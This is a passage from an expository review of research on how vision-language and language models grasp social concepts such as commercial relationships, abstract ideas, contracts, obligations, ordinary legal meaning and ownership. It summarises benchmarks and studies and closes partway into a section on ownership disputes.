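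All these systems learned from PISC's own labels, so the scores show how well a specialised classifier can learn the annotators' habits. They are weak evidence about general vision-language models, which have to work out from the question what "commercial" covers. Wu and colleagues' system, ConSoR, falls between a specialised classifier and a general model. It adds a small trainable network to CLIP, a general model from OpenAI that learned to match images with captions. Some of its knowledge about roses and rings therefore comes from captions written for other purposes. Wu and colleagues report a 12.2% gain over earlier methods on PISC, but the GRITv2 models show that an overall gain does not guarantee a gain on commercial pairs.

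A fairer test would use photographs of people whose relationships the tester knows. The same two people could stand on either side of the same shop counter, once as a seller and a customer and once as employees chatting before opening. A system that could not tell the two pictures apart should indicate this in its output, as with the marked taxi.

### Justice, votes and other abstract ideas

A photograph can show the people in a social relation, such as two colleagues, but it can only suggest an abstract idea like justice, for example by showing a courtroom. In *Seeing the Intangible*, Martinez Pandiani and Presutti (2023) reviewed attempts to classify still images by such ideas. They found 38 relevant papers in leading computer vision journals and conferences, then examined eight works in detail, which they grouped into six approaches from 2016 to 2022.

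Most of these approaches used between 8,000 and 14,000 images, often advertisements or social media posts. One popular collection has 13,938 advertisements that people have labelled with symbolic meanings, such as danger, fun, beauty and death. Larger collections often leave such ideas out. Open Images, which has nine million pictures, includes labels for "peace" and "violence", but its creators marked these labels as unsuitable for training.

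The results were poor. Martinez Pandiani and Presutti compare them by F1 score, which combines precision P (how often the system is right when it gives a label) with recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A system that found 20% of the pictures labelled "justice", and was right 30% of the time when it gave that label, would score 0.24. The reported scores, which are averages that weight all labels equally, ranged from 0.15 to 0.25.

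The highest-scoring system learned from a million political images, about a hundred times more than the others had. It could also use the accompanying news articles during training, but not during testing. Martinez Pandiani and Presutti therefore doubt that more data alone will solve the problem.

They calculated the 0.25 themselves by averaging the published scores for individual words. These included "justice", "vote", "election" and "senate", but also "white", "Tuesday" and "Thursday". Most photographs probably don't show what day of the week it is. The average is therefore weak evidence about justice or voting in particular, and not directly comparable with scores for danger and beauty in advertisements.

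Most research on "abstract" images has not measured whether systems grasp institutions. Voting, unlike danger or beauty, is a social concept in the relevant sense, and the same photograph of someone putting a piece of paper in a box could show an election, a raffle or a suggestion box.

Martinez Pandiani and Presutti also suggest that purely statistical systems may not be enough, because half the approaches added hand-built knowledge or intermediate features. The scores do not clearly support this. On the advertisements, a system that used a knowledge graph scored 0.15 and an earlier system without one scored 0.16, though they used different numbers of images. All these systems predate today's vision-language models, so the survey is better evidence about what the tests measured than about what models can do now.

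### How a picture of fire comes to mean "angry"

People often depict an abstract idea by drawing a related object, such as a ballot box for voting or scales for justice. Linguists call it metonymy when one thing stands for another from the same situation, as "the crown" stands for a monarchy. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and process them through a series of layers, reach abstract ideas in a similar way.

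In their main example, an icon shows a face, flames and pinkish colours, and the abstract idea is "angry". Their hypothesis was that the network first detects colours and shapes, then something like fire, and uses the fire to reach "angry". They tested it as follows:

1. They chose 1,355 words that people had rated as fairly abstract but easy to picture, and downloaded 269,610 icons for them.
2. They had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, list what was visible in the icons and classify each item as a visual property, an object, an abstract idea or written text.
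3. For each layer of the network they trained a transcoder, a second network that imitates one of the layer's calculations using a limited number of internal features. Each transcoder had 49,152 features, of which at most 1,024 could be active at once.
4. They worked backwards from the score for the abstract word, measuring how much each feature contributed to later ones. In symbols, the contribution of feature s to feature t is a_s × ∂a_t/∂a_s, where a is a feature's activity. This is the activity of s multiplied by how much t changes when s changes slightly.
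5. They named the features by checking which visible items their activity went with.

The main network was OpenCLIP-ViT-B-32, a version of CLIP, which ranked the right word first for 74.3% of the test images. Visual properties such as colour made up the largest share of the contributions in every layer, but the shares of objects, abstract ideas and text gradually grew in later layers. In one example path from Ding and colleagues, features for "snowflake" and "white" lead to "merry".

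They then added random noise to the features on the paths that seemed to matter most. Fairly strong noise on features carrying half of the total contribution cut the probability of the right word by a factor of more than seven. Matched noise on other features had a tiny effect. In another test, they kept the features on the paths they had found and restored only 3–4% of the others, and the score for the right word almost recovered.

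These tests show that the network uses the paths, but they do not isolate the step from fire to anger. The noise also affected features for colours and shapes, and a feature's name reflects only what it tends to accompany. A more direct test would suppress the fire feature alone and check whether the network gets worse at identifying "angry" but not "kitchen".

To check whether the links made sense to people, Ding and colleagues had three annotators judge 300 links between features and abstract words. Where at least two agreed, they classed 45.6% of the links as metonymy and 74.6% as having some specific connection with the word, compared with 22.9% for deliberately mismatched links.

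The links between visible items and abstract words also don't seem to simply reflect how often the words appear together. Ding and colleagues compared the importance of each visible item with how often its name appeared alongside the abstract word in the training captions, and found average correlations of only about 0.07.

For social concepts, one weakness of this route is that a network may learn conventions about pictures rather than anything about the concepts themselves. It might go from a gavel to "court", and most people would understand the icon, but judges in England and Wales do not use gavels. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their icons rely on cultural conventions and are much simpler than photographs. They also excluded words that are hard to picture, such as "truth", and many institutional words, such as "liability", might be hard to picture too.

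Recognising the icon for voting is a form of sorting typical cases. It requires no knowledge of who may vote or what effect a vote has. A network that relied on the ballot box would also classify a picture of a raffle as voting.

### When a written label is good evidence

Some of the icons had the abstract word written on them. Ding and colleagues found that CLIP processed these icons by a different route, from shapes to text features and then directly to the answer. This route was much weaker in DINOv2, a network that learned from images without captions.

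Reliance on text has caused problems before. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when someone stuck a piece of paper reading "iPod" on it. This was clearly an error, because the label did not change what the object was.

A label sometimes creates the social status it describes. If a waiter puts a "Reserved" sign on a restaurant table, the table is reserved, although nothing else about it has changed. A system that ignored the sign because it had learned to distrust written labels would get the table's status wrong. The sign works because the waiter has the authority to reserve tables, so a customer could not reserve one by putting the same sign on it.

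More often, a label is evidence of a status that something else created. A hospital makes someone a nurse on its staff by hiring them, then gives them a badge. A nurse who leaves the badge at home is still a nurse, and a thief who steals it does not become one. How far to trust the badge depends on how often people with and without the status wear one:

odds of being a nurse given the badge = odds before seeing it × P(badge | nurse) / P(badge | not a nurse)

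Suppose half the people on a ward are nurses, and 95% of the nurses but only 1% of the others wear a badge reading "Nurse". The odds for someone wearing the badge are then 95 to 1. At a fancy-dress party where one guest in a hundred is a nurse, and nurses are no more likely than anyone else to come as one, the badge changes nothing and the odds stay at 1 to 99. (Again, the figures are invented.)

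A test could therefore show the same badge on a ward, at a party and on a shop mannequin, and ask who works as a nurse. Labelling the mannequin a nurse would repeat the apple mistake, but a model should still use the badge on the ward, where it is the best evidence in the picture.

### Three causes of a wrong answer

When a model gets such a question wrong, it may have detected the wrong things in the picture, lacked the relevant knowledge, or combined what it detected with that knowledge incorrectly. Most tests of visual question answering report only whether the answer was right. These tests follow the pattern of VQA, a dataset released in 2015. Online workers judged whether its questions about photographs required common sense, and how old a person would have to be to answer them. For nearly half the questions, at least three in ten workers thought common sense was necessary; for fewer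 than a fifth, at least six in ten did. Their most common estimate of the age required was five to eight.

No children took the test, so these were opinions about difficulty. But they suggest that a high score on such questions would be little evidence of understanding institutions. Six-year-olds can often pick out the bride in a photograph, but few could say whether marriage makes her liable for her husband's debts.

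*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.6-7B (2024) and Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025), to find out whether they had failed to register something in an image or had registered it and not used it. The questions asked about an object's colour, material or shape. For a question about a yellow car, the researchers converted the model's activity for the part of the image showing the car into a ranking of words. If "yellow" ranked above the other colours across the layers, a small classifier counted this as a sign that the model had registered the colour. The researchers separately tested whether the model had located the car.

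By this measure, LLaVA had registered the necessary evidence in 84.4% of the cases it got wrong, and Qwen in 70.0%. The classifier can make mistakes, so Veikherman and colleagues also calculated lower bounds, as follows:

1. Let μ be the share of errors where the evidence was present, and m the share where the classifier found nothing.
2. The classifier should find nothing in most of the cases where the evidence really was absent. To estimate how often, they added noise to the object in each image and measured the share m′ where it then found nothing.
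3. They assumed that m′ is, if anything, too low an estimate. In that case m is at least (1 − μ) × m′.
4. Rearranging gives μ ≥ 1 − m/m′.

For example, if the classifier found nothing in 15% of errors normally and 60% with noise, the evidence would have been present in at least 75% of the errors. The actual lower bounds were 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen.

As a further check, they increased the models' attention to the relevant part of the image. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the classifier had found the evidence and 12% of the others. The difference supports their diagnosis, although most of the errors remained.

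Veikherman and colleagues warn against extending their findings to questions that require both visual evidence and background knowledge, such as which company made a car. A model that answers wrongly may have lacked the evidence, lacked the knowledge, or failed to combine them, and their method cannot separate these causes. Most questions about social status also require both, so the findings do not show that models detect most badges and wedding rings but fail to use them.

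A tester can partly separate the causes of a wrong answer by asking simpler questions. Suppose a photograph shows a football referee holding up a red card to a player, and the question is whether the player may stay on the pitch. The tester also asks what colour the card is and, without the photograph, what a red card means.

| Colour of the card | Meaning of a red card | May the player stay on? | Likely cause |
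|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The model did not detect or use the cue |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model lacks the knowledge |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The model failed to combine them |

The first row describes what happened with the New York dashcam clip, where a Gemini model applied a correct rule to a red light that was not there. The row covers two faults, since a model that names the wrong colour may or may not have the right one in its internal activity. The remedy depends on the fault. More text about football would not help a model that mistakes red for yellow, and a model that doesn't know the rules would not benefit from better image processing.

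A correct answer also needs checking, because the system could have inferred it from other clues, such as the player walking off with his head down. The tester could change only the card's color, from red to yellow, which would normally allow the player to stay on. Or the tester could keep the card red and put it in the hand of an angry spectator, who has no power to send anyone off.

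## Contracts

A referee's red card has an effect because of who is holding it, but almost any two adults can make a contract, and they may need only a few words to do it. In England and other common-law countries, where judges' past decisions are a major source of law, a contract normally needs:

1. an offer, in which one person proposes definite terms
2. an acceptance of those terms
3. consideration, which means that each side gives or promises something in exchange
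4. capacity, the legal ability to make contracts, which the law limits for children, for example
5. an intention to be legally bound

In Searle's formula "X counts as Y in context C", the legal system is C, and changing it can change whether an agreement counts as a contract. German law, for example, does not require consideration.

*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), which tests models on Indian contract law, includes several classic cases on offer and acceptance. In an English case from 1953, the court treated goods on the shelves of a Boots pharmacy as an invitation to customers to make an offer, so there was no sale until the shop accepted the offer at the till. In an 1893 case, the court treated an advertisement as an offer. The makers of the Carbolic Smoke Ball had promised £100 to anyone who used it as directed and still caught influenza, as Mrs Carlill did. In an Indian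 case from 1913, a servant found his employer's missing nephew but could not claim the reward, because he had not known about it at the time. Someone who did the same things knowing about the reward could have claimed it.

Once a contract exists, each side owes the other what it promised. If one side breaks its promise, the other can usually claim money for the loss and sometimes get a court order requiring it to keep the promise. The duties end when both sides have carried them out or agree to release each other. A court may also excuse someone from a duty, as an English court did in 1863 for the owner of a music hall that had burned down.

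### The same words in two settings

Suppose Rosa, who lives in England, sends the message "£300 to paint the kitchen by Friday?" and gets the reply "Deal". If the reply is from a decorator, he and Rosa probably have a contract, because she has offered money for work, he has accepted, and courts presume that people intend their business agreements to be legally binding. If the reply is from her husband, they probably don't have one, because courts presume that couples who live together don't intend everyday domestic arrangements to be legally binding. Evidence can rebut either presumption. A separating couple dividing up their savings, for example, may well intend to be bound.

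If nobody paints the kitchen and Rosa has to hire someone else for £380, she can normally claim the extra £80 from the decorator but not from her husband. If she and the decorator agree on Wednesday to call the job off, each releases the other from a legal duty, but her husband has no such duty to be released from.

He has still made a promise, and Rosa can reasonably be annoyed if he breaks it. A contract is also different from the written record of it. Rosa and the decorator could have agreed by phone, and deleting the messages would only make their contract harder to prove.

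It also differs from a prediction of what people will do. Rosa may know that the decorator is unreliable and that her husband always keeps his word, so she expects her husband to paint the kitchen even though only the decorator is legally bound to. A language model that had learned what usually happens after messages like these could correctly predict who will paint the kitchen but still be wrong about who is obliged to do it.

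A model that relied on the price and the deadline would give the same answer for the decorator and the husband. Indian courts often enforce family settlements, in which relatives agree how to divide property, so a model would also get some cases wrong if it learned the shortcut that agreements within families never bind. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* includes a question about these settlements.

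### Finding a clause, stating a rule and applying it

Questions about contracts can test different abilities, such as finding a clause in a long document, stating a rule of contract law, or applying a rule to new facts. LegalBench, a collection of 162 legal tasks that lawyers and computer scientists released in 2023, separates several such abilities. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) lists issue-spotting, rule application and interpretation among its types of task.

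*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reproduces some of the contract tasks. In one, the model reads a clause and answers whether it gives somebody outside the contract a right to enforce it. Another gives the model the American rule that the Uniform Commercial Code governs contracts for goods, while the common law governs contracts for services and land. The model then has to decide which governs a particular contract, which can be easy (buying a car) or hard (buying a kitchen that the seller also installs).

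A model can often find a clause by looking for typical phrases. *ContractEval* (2025) tests clause-level review of commercial contracts. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) plants ten kinds of contradiction in legal texts, which are harder to find because each of the two clauses can look normal on its own. For example, one clause might give a tenant 30 days to pay the rent while another lets the landlord end the lease after 20.

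When a model states a rule from memory, it may give an outdated one or make one up. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* tests this with a change in Indian law. Someone whose contract has been broken may be able to have another person do the work and recover the cost, but must now give at least 30 days' written notice first. A model fails if it rates its confidence above 9 while applying the courts' discretion under the old law or inventing a notice period. This is a good test because the old rule probably appears in many more judgments and textbooks than the new one.

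A model can state a rule correctly and still misapply it, as Mancoridis and colleagues found for other concepts. The most informative recent tests of contract understanding therefore give models a dispute to resolve using a document or set of rules.

### Predicting a missing clause

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a clause in each of three real contracts and tested whether people and models could work out its effect from the rest. Both the people and the models read the contract and a short description of a dispute, then chose one of four answers. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, xAI's Grok 4.2, and two Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1.

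In one contract, a law firm agreed to represent an injured worker for 33.3% of whatever he recovered, or 40% once it had filed a complaint in court. In the invented dispute, the worker accepts $60,000 directly from his employer's lawyer the next day without telling the firm. The hidden clause entitles the firm to its full percentage anyway, so he would owe about $20,000.

Across the three contracts, 465 members of the public chose the right answer 55% of the time, 48 lawyers and judges 59%, and the models 88%. Guessing would give 25%. Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes, while GLM 5.1 scored 70%.

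To test whether the models relied on the particular contract or on what such contracts usually provide, Arbel and Hoffman gave them only the contract's title and the dispute. Accuracy fell to 68% overall, but it did not fall for the law firm's contract or for another about an order of bottles, so the models evidently did not need the text of these two. On the third, about a talent agency's commission for a cancelled concert, accuracy was barely better than chance without the text. The best models scored over 90% with the text, though another clause helped by stating that a cancellation does not affect the agency's right to commission.

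Arbel and Hoffman then tested the models on 119 commercial contracts, mostly from 2026, and they scored 87%. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the training data for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended in August 2025, and both models did just as well on the 112 contracts filed after that.

The models were right 94% of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or commercial default, but only 60% of the time when the clause departed from that default. All six models missed the same five clauses, each of which reversed a common default. One of them let a company sublicense its rights to anyone without asking the owner.

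These figures imply that about four-fifths of the hidden clauses followed the default. As with the taxi markings, a system that always assumed the default would score about 80% overall but miss nearly all the unusual clauses, so the 60% is better evidence than the 87% that the models had used the text. The 60% is rough because another model decided which clauses were unusual.

The models also made a mistake that people made much less often. In 84 runs, they correctly concluded that a tea company had to pay for surplus bottles, and Arbel and Hoffman then asked at what price. All 84 answers were wrong. Of these, 81 gave the contract's list price, although the hidden clause let the seller choose between current market prices and the cost of materials plus storage. The list price was in the first section of the contract, so the models may have given too much weight to the visible terms.

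Arbel and Hoffman want courts to treat a model's prediction of a missing contract clause as evidence, and suggest that parties could agree in advance on which model to use. They accept that a clause somebody has hidden differs from one that nobody wrote, and that their results provide little evidence about cases where the parties would have disagreed. Knowing what two companies owe each other also takes more than predicting what they wrote, because courts sometimes refuse to enforce written terms.

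### Applying rules supplied in the question

Deontic reasoning is reasoning about what people must, may and must not do. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena et al., 2026) contains 6,232 such tasks on airline baggage fees and on American taxes, housing law and immigration appeals. Each task includes the relevant rules, so a model does not have to remember them.

They had models either answer directly or translate the rules and facts into a program in Prolog, a language designed for logical rules, which then computed the answer. In some runs the models saw worked examples first. These are the shares of baggage fees that four models from 2025 got right to within a dollar:

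| Model | Direct answer | Program, no examples | Program, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 37.8% | 18.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 28.4% | 40.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.9% | 2.5% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | 5.7% | 85.8% |

A few examples raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 6% to 86%, although the rules and the passengers were the same in every column. The lower score therefore cannot mean that the model was unable to work with the airline's rules. The examples may have shown it how to handle a clause it had misread, or just how to write a program that runs.

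Examples did not help on every task, and the best score on federal income tax, 44.4%, was achieved by o3 without them. All these scores are for subsets that Dou and colleagues selected for difficulty, such as 80 of the 300 baggage tasks and 35 of the 100 tax calculations, so they do not indicate typical error rates. The subsets are also small, so the true score behind the 44.4% could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 60%.

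### Obligation and permission

Some deontic reasoning is much simpler than calculating tax. For example, if a tenant must repaint the flat, they are allowed to repaint it. Logicians write the general rule as OA ⇒ PA, where O means "it is obligatory that" and P means "it is permitted that". Its contrapositive is ¬PA ⇒ ¬OA, meaning that if something is not permitted, it is not obligatory. The two are logically equivalent, so anyone who accepts one should accept the other.

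Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that even the best models they tested were often inconsistent on normative inferences. The models had difficulty with negation and, like people, did better when a conclusion agreed with common sense.

Some of the inconsistency may come from the wording of the test. One example of the first pattern goes from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health". In ordinary English, "can choose to" suggests that you are free not to, so a model that rejects this inference may be interpreting the wording correctly.

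Standard deontic logic also conflicts with how people talk. It allows the inference from "You must post the letter" to "You must post the letter or ...", because anyone who posts the letter has done one or the other, but nobody would accept burning it as a way to comply. People who hear that they may travel to Japan or France also conclude that they may travel to Japan, which does not follow in the standard logic. Ozeki and colleagues included both patterns to see whether models followed the logic or ordinary usage. The second pattern matters in contracts because a buyer who has agreed that the seller may deliver on Monday or Tuesday can hardly complain when the goods arrive on Monday.

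To stop models from relying on common sense, the researchers also made up words, as in "It is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet". Like the rule about boat wardens, this guards against memorisation, but a made-up verb is a much weaker test than an invented institution because doing the act confers no status and not doing it has no consequences. Arbel and Hoffman came closer to the stronger test when they rewrote their three contracts to favour the other party. The models' predictions changed with the text, though the contracts were still of familiar kinds.

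Models can use the word "must" as a shortcut for identifying obligations, but the word is unreliable. "It must be raining" imposes no duty, and a lease can impose one without the word, as in "The tenant will pay the rent on the first of each month." *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that adding words of obligation to a sentence made models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, more likely to judge that it expressed an obligation. Having the models reason before answering reduced the effect.

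In their own writing, models use expressions of obligation such as "must", "should" and "have to" less often than people do. *The Deontic Gap* (2026) found that people giving advice used them about 48 to 51 times per 10,000 words, while the eleven models in the comparison used them between 13 and 34 times. This could affect users, since a tenant who reads "you may want to give 30 days' notice" could reasonably think that notice is optional. The difference does not show that the models understood the obligations any less well.

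*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) tests the contracts that models make themselves. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol negotiate in a simulation, and their contracts can include remedies, such as a lower payment after a short delivery. The paper compares the value of each contract with what a perfectly rational negotiator would achieve. This measures whether an agreement is worth having, not whether it would bind anyone. Whether it would bind anyone becomes a practical question when a model runs a real shop and makes agreements with customers.

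### No vehicles in the park

People may agree that a rule binds them but disagree about what it covers. Legal philosophers often discuss the rule "no vehicles in the park". It clearly excludes a family car, but Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, ask whether it also excludes skateboards, wheelchairs and ambulances. People may likewise disagree about what the insurance exclusion for a "public or livery conveyance" covers.

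Many American judges begin with the ordinary meaning of such words, which is how ordinary speakers would understand them in a legal text. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English. But those speakers could disagree for several reasons. "Vehicle" is vague, so some people will include a skateboard and others will not. Everybody would call an ambulance a vehicle, but many would still let it in to reach an injured jogger, because whoever wrote the rule presumably wanted to protect visitors. Others would say that the ambulance broke the rule for a good reason.

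Experiments confirm that people consider both the letter and the spirit of a rule when judging whether someone has broken it. According to *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), earlier work found that models' judgments correlated very highly with people's, but the examples had been online before the models were trained. The models' answers also varied less than people's. On the park rule, this could mean that a model always gives the majority's answer about the ambulance.

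### Asking the same question in nine ways

Insurance contracts lead to many real disputes about the ordinary meaning of words. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested models on 138 disputes that an earlier study had based on real policies. In one, a driver's policy covers "car accessories (while in or on the car)", and an accident damages his GPS device. The question is whether ordinary speakers would call the device an accessory.

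In the earlier study, more than 1,300 American native speakers of English had judged these disputes, about 30 per dispute. They could answer yes, no or "can't decide". In 84 of the disputes, most respondents thought the policyholder was covered.

Purushothama and colleagues gave the same disputes to 15 models: GPT-4, the much older GPT-2, and 13 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Mistral and Gemma families, with up to 70 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). Most had little or no training beyond predicting text and following instructions. The researchers chose such models to test the claim that training on a vast amount of text is enough for a model to learn what people ordinarily mean.

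They asked about each dispute in nine ways that differed in form but not in substance:

| Question about John's insurance | Answer that means "covered" |
|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes |
| Is John not covered? | No |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Yes |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | No |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | No |
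| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Yes |
| Choose: A. Covered, B. Not covered | A |
| Choose: A. Not covered, B. Covered | B |

They compared the probabilities that each model gave to "yes" and "no" (or "A" and "B") as the first word of its answer, without generating the full answer.

Fifteen models answered nine questions about each of 138 disputes. In nine of the 2,070 model-dispute pairs, the model gave the same judgment in response to all nine questions. In the largest Llama models, replacing "Do you agree that John is covered?" with "Do you agree that John is not covered?" changed the share of "covered" judgments by about 45 percentage points.

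Some models' answers seem not to have depended on the disputes at all. When asked the plain yes-or-no question, six models gave the same judgment in at least 127 of the 138 disputes. A model that always answered "yes" or "A" would judge John covered on five of the nine questions and not covered on the other four. The smallest instruction-trained Llama model split five to four on 129 of the 138 disputes, as one would expect from a model that mostly answers yes.

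GPT-4 was much more consistent. It gave the same judgment on all nine versions of the question for only five disputes, but on at least seven versions for 125 disputes. Full agreement is also a demanding standard, since "Do you disagree that John is not covered?" is confusing for people too. The people in the earlier study saw only one version of the question, so nobody knows how much their answers would have changed with the wording.

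### Agreement with people

To compare the models with people, Purushothama and colleagues took the probability a model gave to "covered" and subtracted the probability it gave to "not covered". The difference, Δ, runs from −1 to 1. If a model matched people perfectly, the share of people who judged the policyholder covered would be

share covered = 0.5Δ + 0.5

so a Δ of 0 would mean an even split. They then fitted a straight line to each model's results and calculated R², the proportion of the variation in people's judgments that the line accounts for.

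GPT-4 had the best result, an R² of 0.60 on the plain yes-or-no question. The largest instruction-trained Llama model reached 0.52 on that question, and no other model got above 0.3 on any version. On one of the negative questions, that Llama model's judgments tended to go in the opposite direction from people's.

In one dispute, a sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her house. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". GPT-4's Δ was 0.85, which the formula converts to a prediction that about 93% of people would judge her covered, but 17% did.

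GPT-4's probabilities predicted the majority's judgment in 83% of disputes, compared with 61% for always answering "covered". This figure is generous because the researchers used people's answers to choose the best cut-off between the two judgments. They argue that a tool that is wrong about one time in six is not good enough for courts. But judges also misjudge ordinary meaning. Purushothama and colleagues describe a study by Martínez in which GPT-4 agreed with most laypeople on 78% of questions from decided American cases. He concluded that it tracked their consensus at least as well as the courts had. GPT-4 should be compared with judges who use dictionaries and intuition, and on Martínez's results, it does reasonably well.

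Most of the 15 models were small or old, even by 2025 standards. Purushothama and colleagues mention a follow-up in which Petersen and colleagues collected new human judgments and tested GPT-5. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, it was fairly robust to changes in wording, but it still didn't agree well with people. Schneider and Anastasopoulos likewise report that the most advanced commercial models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones, but still sometimes give an implausible answer when forced to choose yes or no. They think models are probably most useful to judges for suggesting arguments on both sides.

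More consistent answers may make a model's mistakes harder to notice. A judge who rewords a question and gets a different answer will see that something is wrong, but will get no such warning if the model gives the same wrong answer each time.

### The case for asking a model

Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, is the best-known judge to consult language models. One case concerned whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" covered his installation of an in-ground trampoline. Newsom asked models for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" and discussed their answers in a separate opinion agreeing with the court's decision. In a later case, he asked about the phrase "physically restrained", because a robber had threatened someone with a gun without touching them.

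Newsom mainly argues that models should reflect how ordinary people use words better than any one judge could, because they learn from a "mind-bogglingly enormous amount of raw data", from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and online comments. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) reports that he initially thought the idea ludicrous but came round to "a pretty firm 'maybe'". In the later case, he described models as a possible aid alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools.

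Other supporters add that models are cheap and could stop judges from picking whichever dictionary suits them. Purushothama and colleagues reply that lawyers could keep rewording a question until a model gives the answer they want. They also doubt that a model's answer about what a word means is based on how people use it. The answer may be based more on what people have written *about* the word, in dictionaries and online discussions.

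Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) object in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that Newsom's approach assumes there is one correct answer. This objection would apply even to a perfectly reliable model. "Landscaping" might mean making a garden look attractive, maintaining its plants, or altering the land in almost any way, and the trampoline may fit only some of these meanings. If a model chooses one meaning and presents it as the only one, it hides the others. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call this "ambiguity collapse".

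Judges also have to choose, but they are supposed to consider the competing readings and give public reasons that the losing side can challenge on appeal. Gur-Arieh and colleagues worry that a confident reply from a model makes the choice look like a fact about English. A bare "yes" would match the majority whether 55 or 95 of 100 people thought the trampoline was landscaping, but a judge might want to weigh the purpose of the policy much more heavily if only 55 did.

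Patel and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of narrowing. They had 500 people and 26 models from six companies answer 25 questions about quantities, such as how many days someone may take to accept a business contract that has no deadline. Courts usually allow a "reasonable" time, which depends on the circumstances. The models gave the reasonable amount, as did about half the people, while the rest of the people gave the ideal amount.

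The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's, but they varied less, and the models occasionally treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. Their answers also tended to favour companies and the government more than people's did, and were closest to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. Patel and colleagues regard these differences as suggestive and in need of more systematic research. The models had to give a number without reasoning or extra context, so they could not answer that it depends on what the contract is for.

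Developers could make this kind of reply more likely by rewarding models for saying when a question has several reasonable answers. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also describe a system for moderating online content in which a model applies several paraphrases of the same policy to each post. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the post to a person. A court could similarly compare the answers to the nine questions about insurance and treat a split as a reason to look more closely at the contract, although a unanimous answer could still be wrong.

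## Ownership

If Rosa's decorator breaks their contract, she has a claim against him and nobody else. Owning the kitchen gives her rights against everyone, since even a stranger has a duty not to walk in and use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) sets out a common view of ownership as a bundle of rights. For a physical object, the owner typically has:

1. a liberty to use it
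2. a right to exclude others, who must not take it or interfere with it
3. a power to let others use it
4. a power to transfer it to a new owner, for example by selling it or giving it away.

These rights have limits. *Ownership and Possession* quotes the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who observed that someone who owns an umbrella in England, France, Russia or China can lend or sell it, but may not poke a neighbour with it. Different people can also hold different rights in the same thing, as when a landlord gives a tenant exclusive use of a flat but keeps the power to sell it. Ownership can bring duties too. In *Ownership*, Friedman (2025) gives the example of a shed whose owner may be liable if it collapses and damages the neighbour's yard.

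Philosophers disagree about which ownership right matters most, and whether any is essential. Many choose the right to exclude people from a thing, while others emphasise the authority to decide how it is used. On all these views, ownership concerns what people may do with a thing, which can differ from what they actually do.

### A borrowed bicycle and a stolen one

Suppose Mina lends Tom her bicycle for a month. Tom keeps it in his garage and has the only key to its lock, so he possesses and controls it. Mina still owns it, though, and Tom may ride it but not sell it. If she had given it to him instead, the handover and every ride afterwards could have looked exactly the same.

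Suppose a thief takes the bicycle from the garage and sells it to Priya, who pays a normal price and suspects nothing. She rides it every day, and her neighbours assume it is hers. In England, a thief normally cannot pass on ownership, so the bicycle still belongs to Mina. In Italy, a buyer in good faith can become the owner of stolen goods. The physical facts are the same in both countries, but the context C in "X counts as Y in context C" is different.

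A person can make a thing without owning it, as a worker does when assembling bicycles in a factory. If Tom turned Mina's bicycle into a sculpture, people's judgments about who owns the sculpture might depend on how he got the bicycle. *Chinese preschoolers' ownership reasoning based on first possession heuristic* describes a study in which Chinese adults thought that a modified object still belonged to its original owner if the person who modified it had only been keeping it for the owner. If the owner had lost the object and that person had found it, the adults thought it belonged to that person.

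People can feel that something is theirs without owning it. In another of Friedman's examples, someone who always sits at the same library table may come to feel that it is theirs, but other people would probably not help them remove a stranger from it.

### Forty-two disputes

In *Who Owns That?*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how people and models judge such disputes. Their Competing Ownership Attribution Task has 42 short scenarios in Chinese about how people acquire, transfer, keep or care for, and help create things, and how they divide them when a group splits up. In one, which resembles Priya's case, someone borrows a music box, lies about owning it, and sells it at a normal price to a buyer who doesn't know it was borrowed. In others, someone weaves a rabbit out of another person's grass, or cares for a lost dog for years before its owner reappears.

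Each scenario has two to four claimants, and respondents divided 100 points among them according to how strongly they thought each one owned the thing. The instructions asked for intuitive judgments rather than legal conclusions. Blazsek and Heintz (2025) note that ordinary intuitions about ownership do not always match property law.

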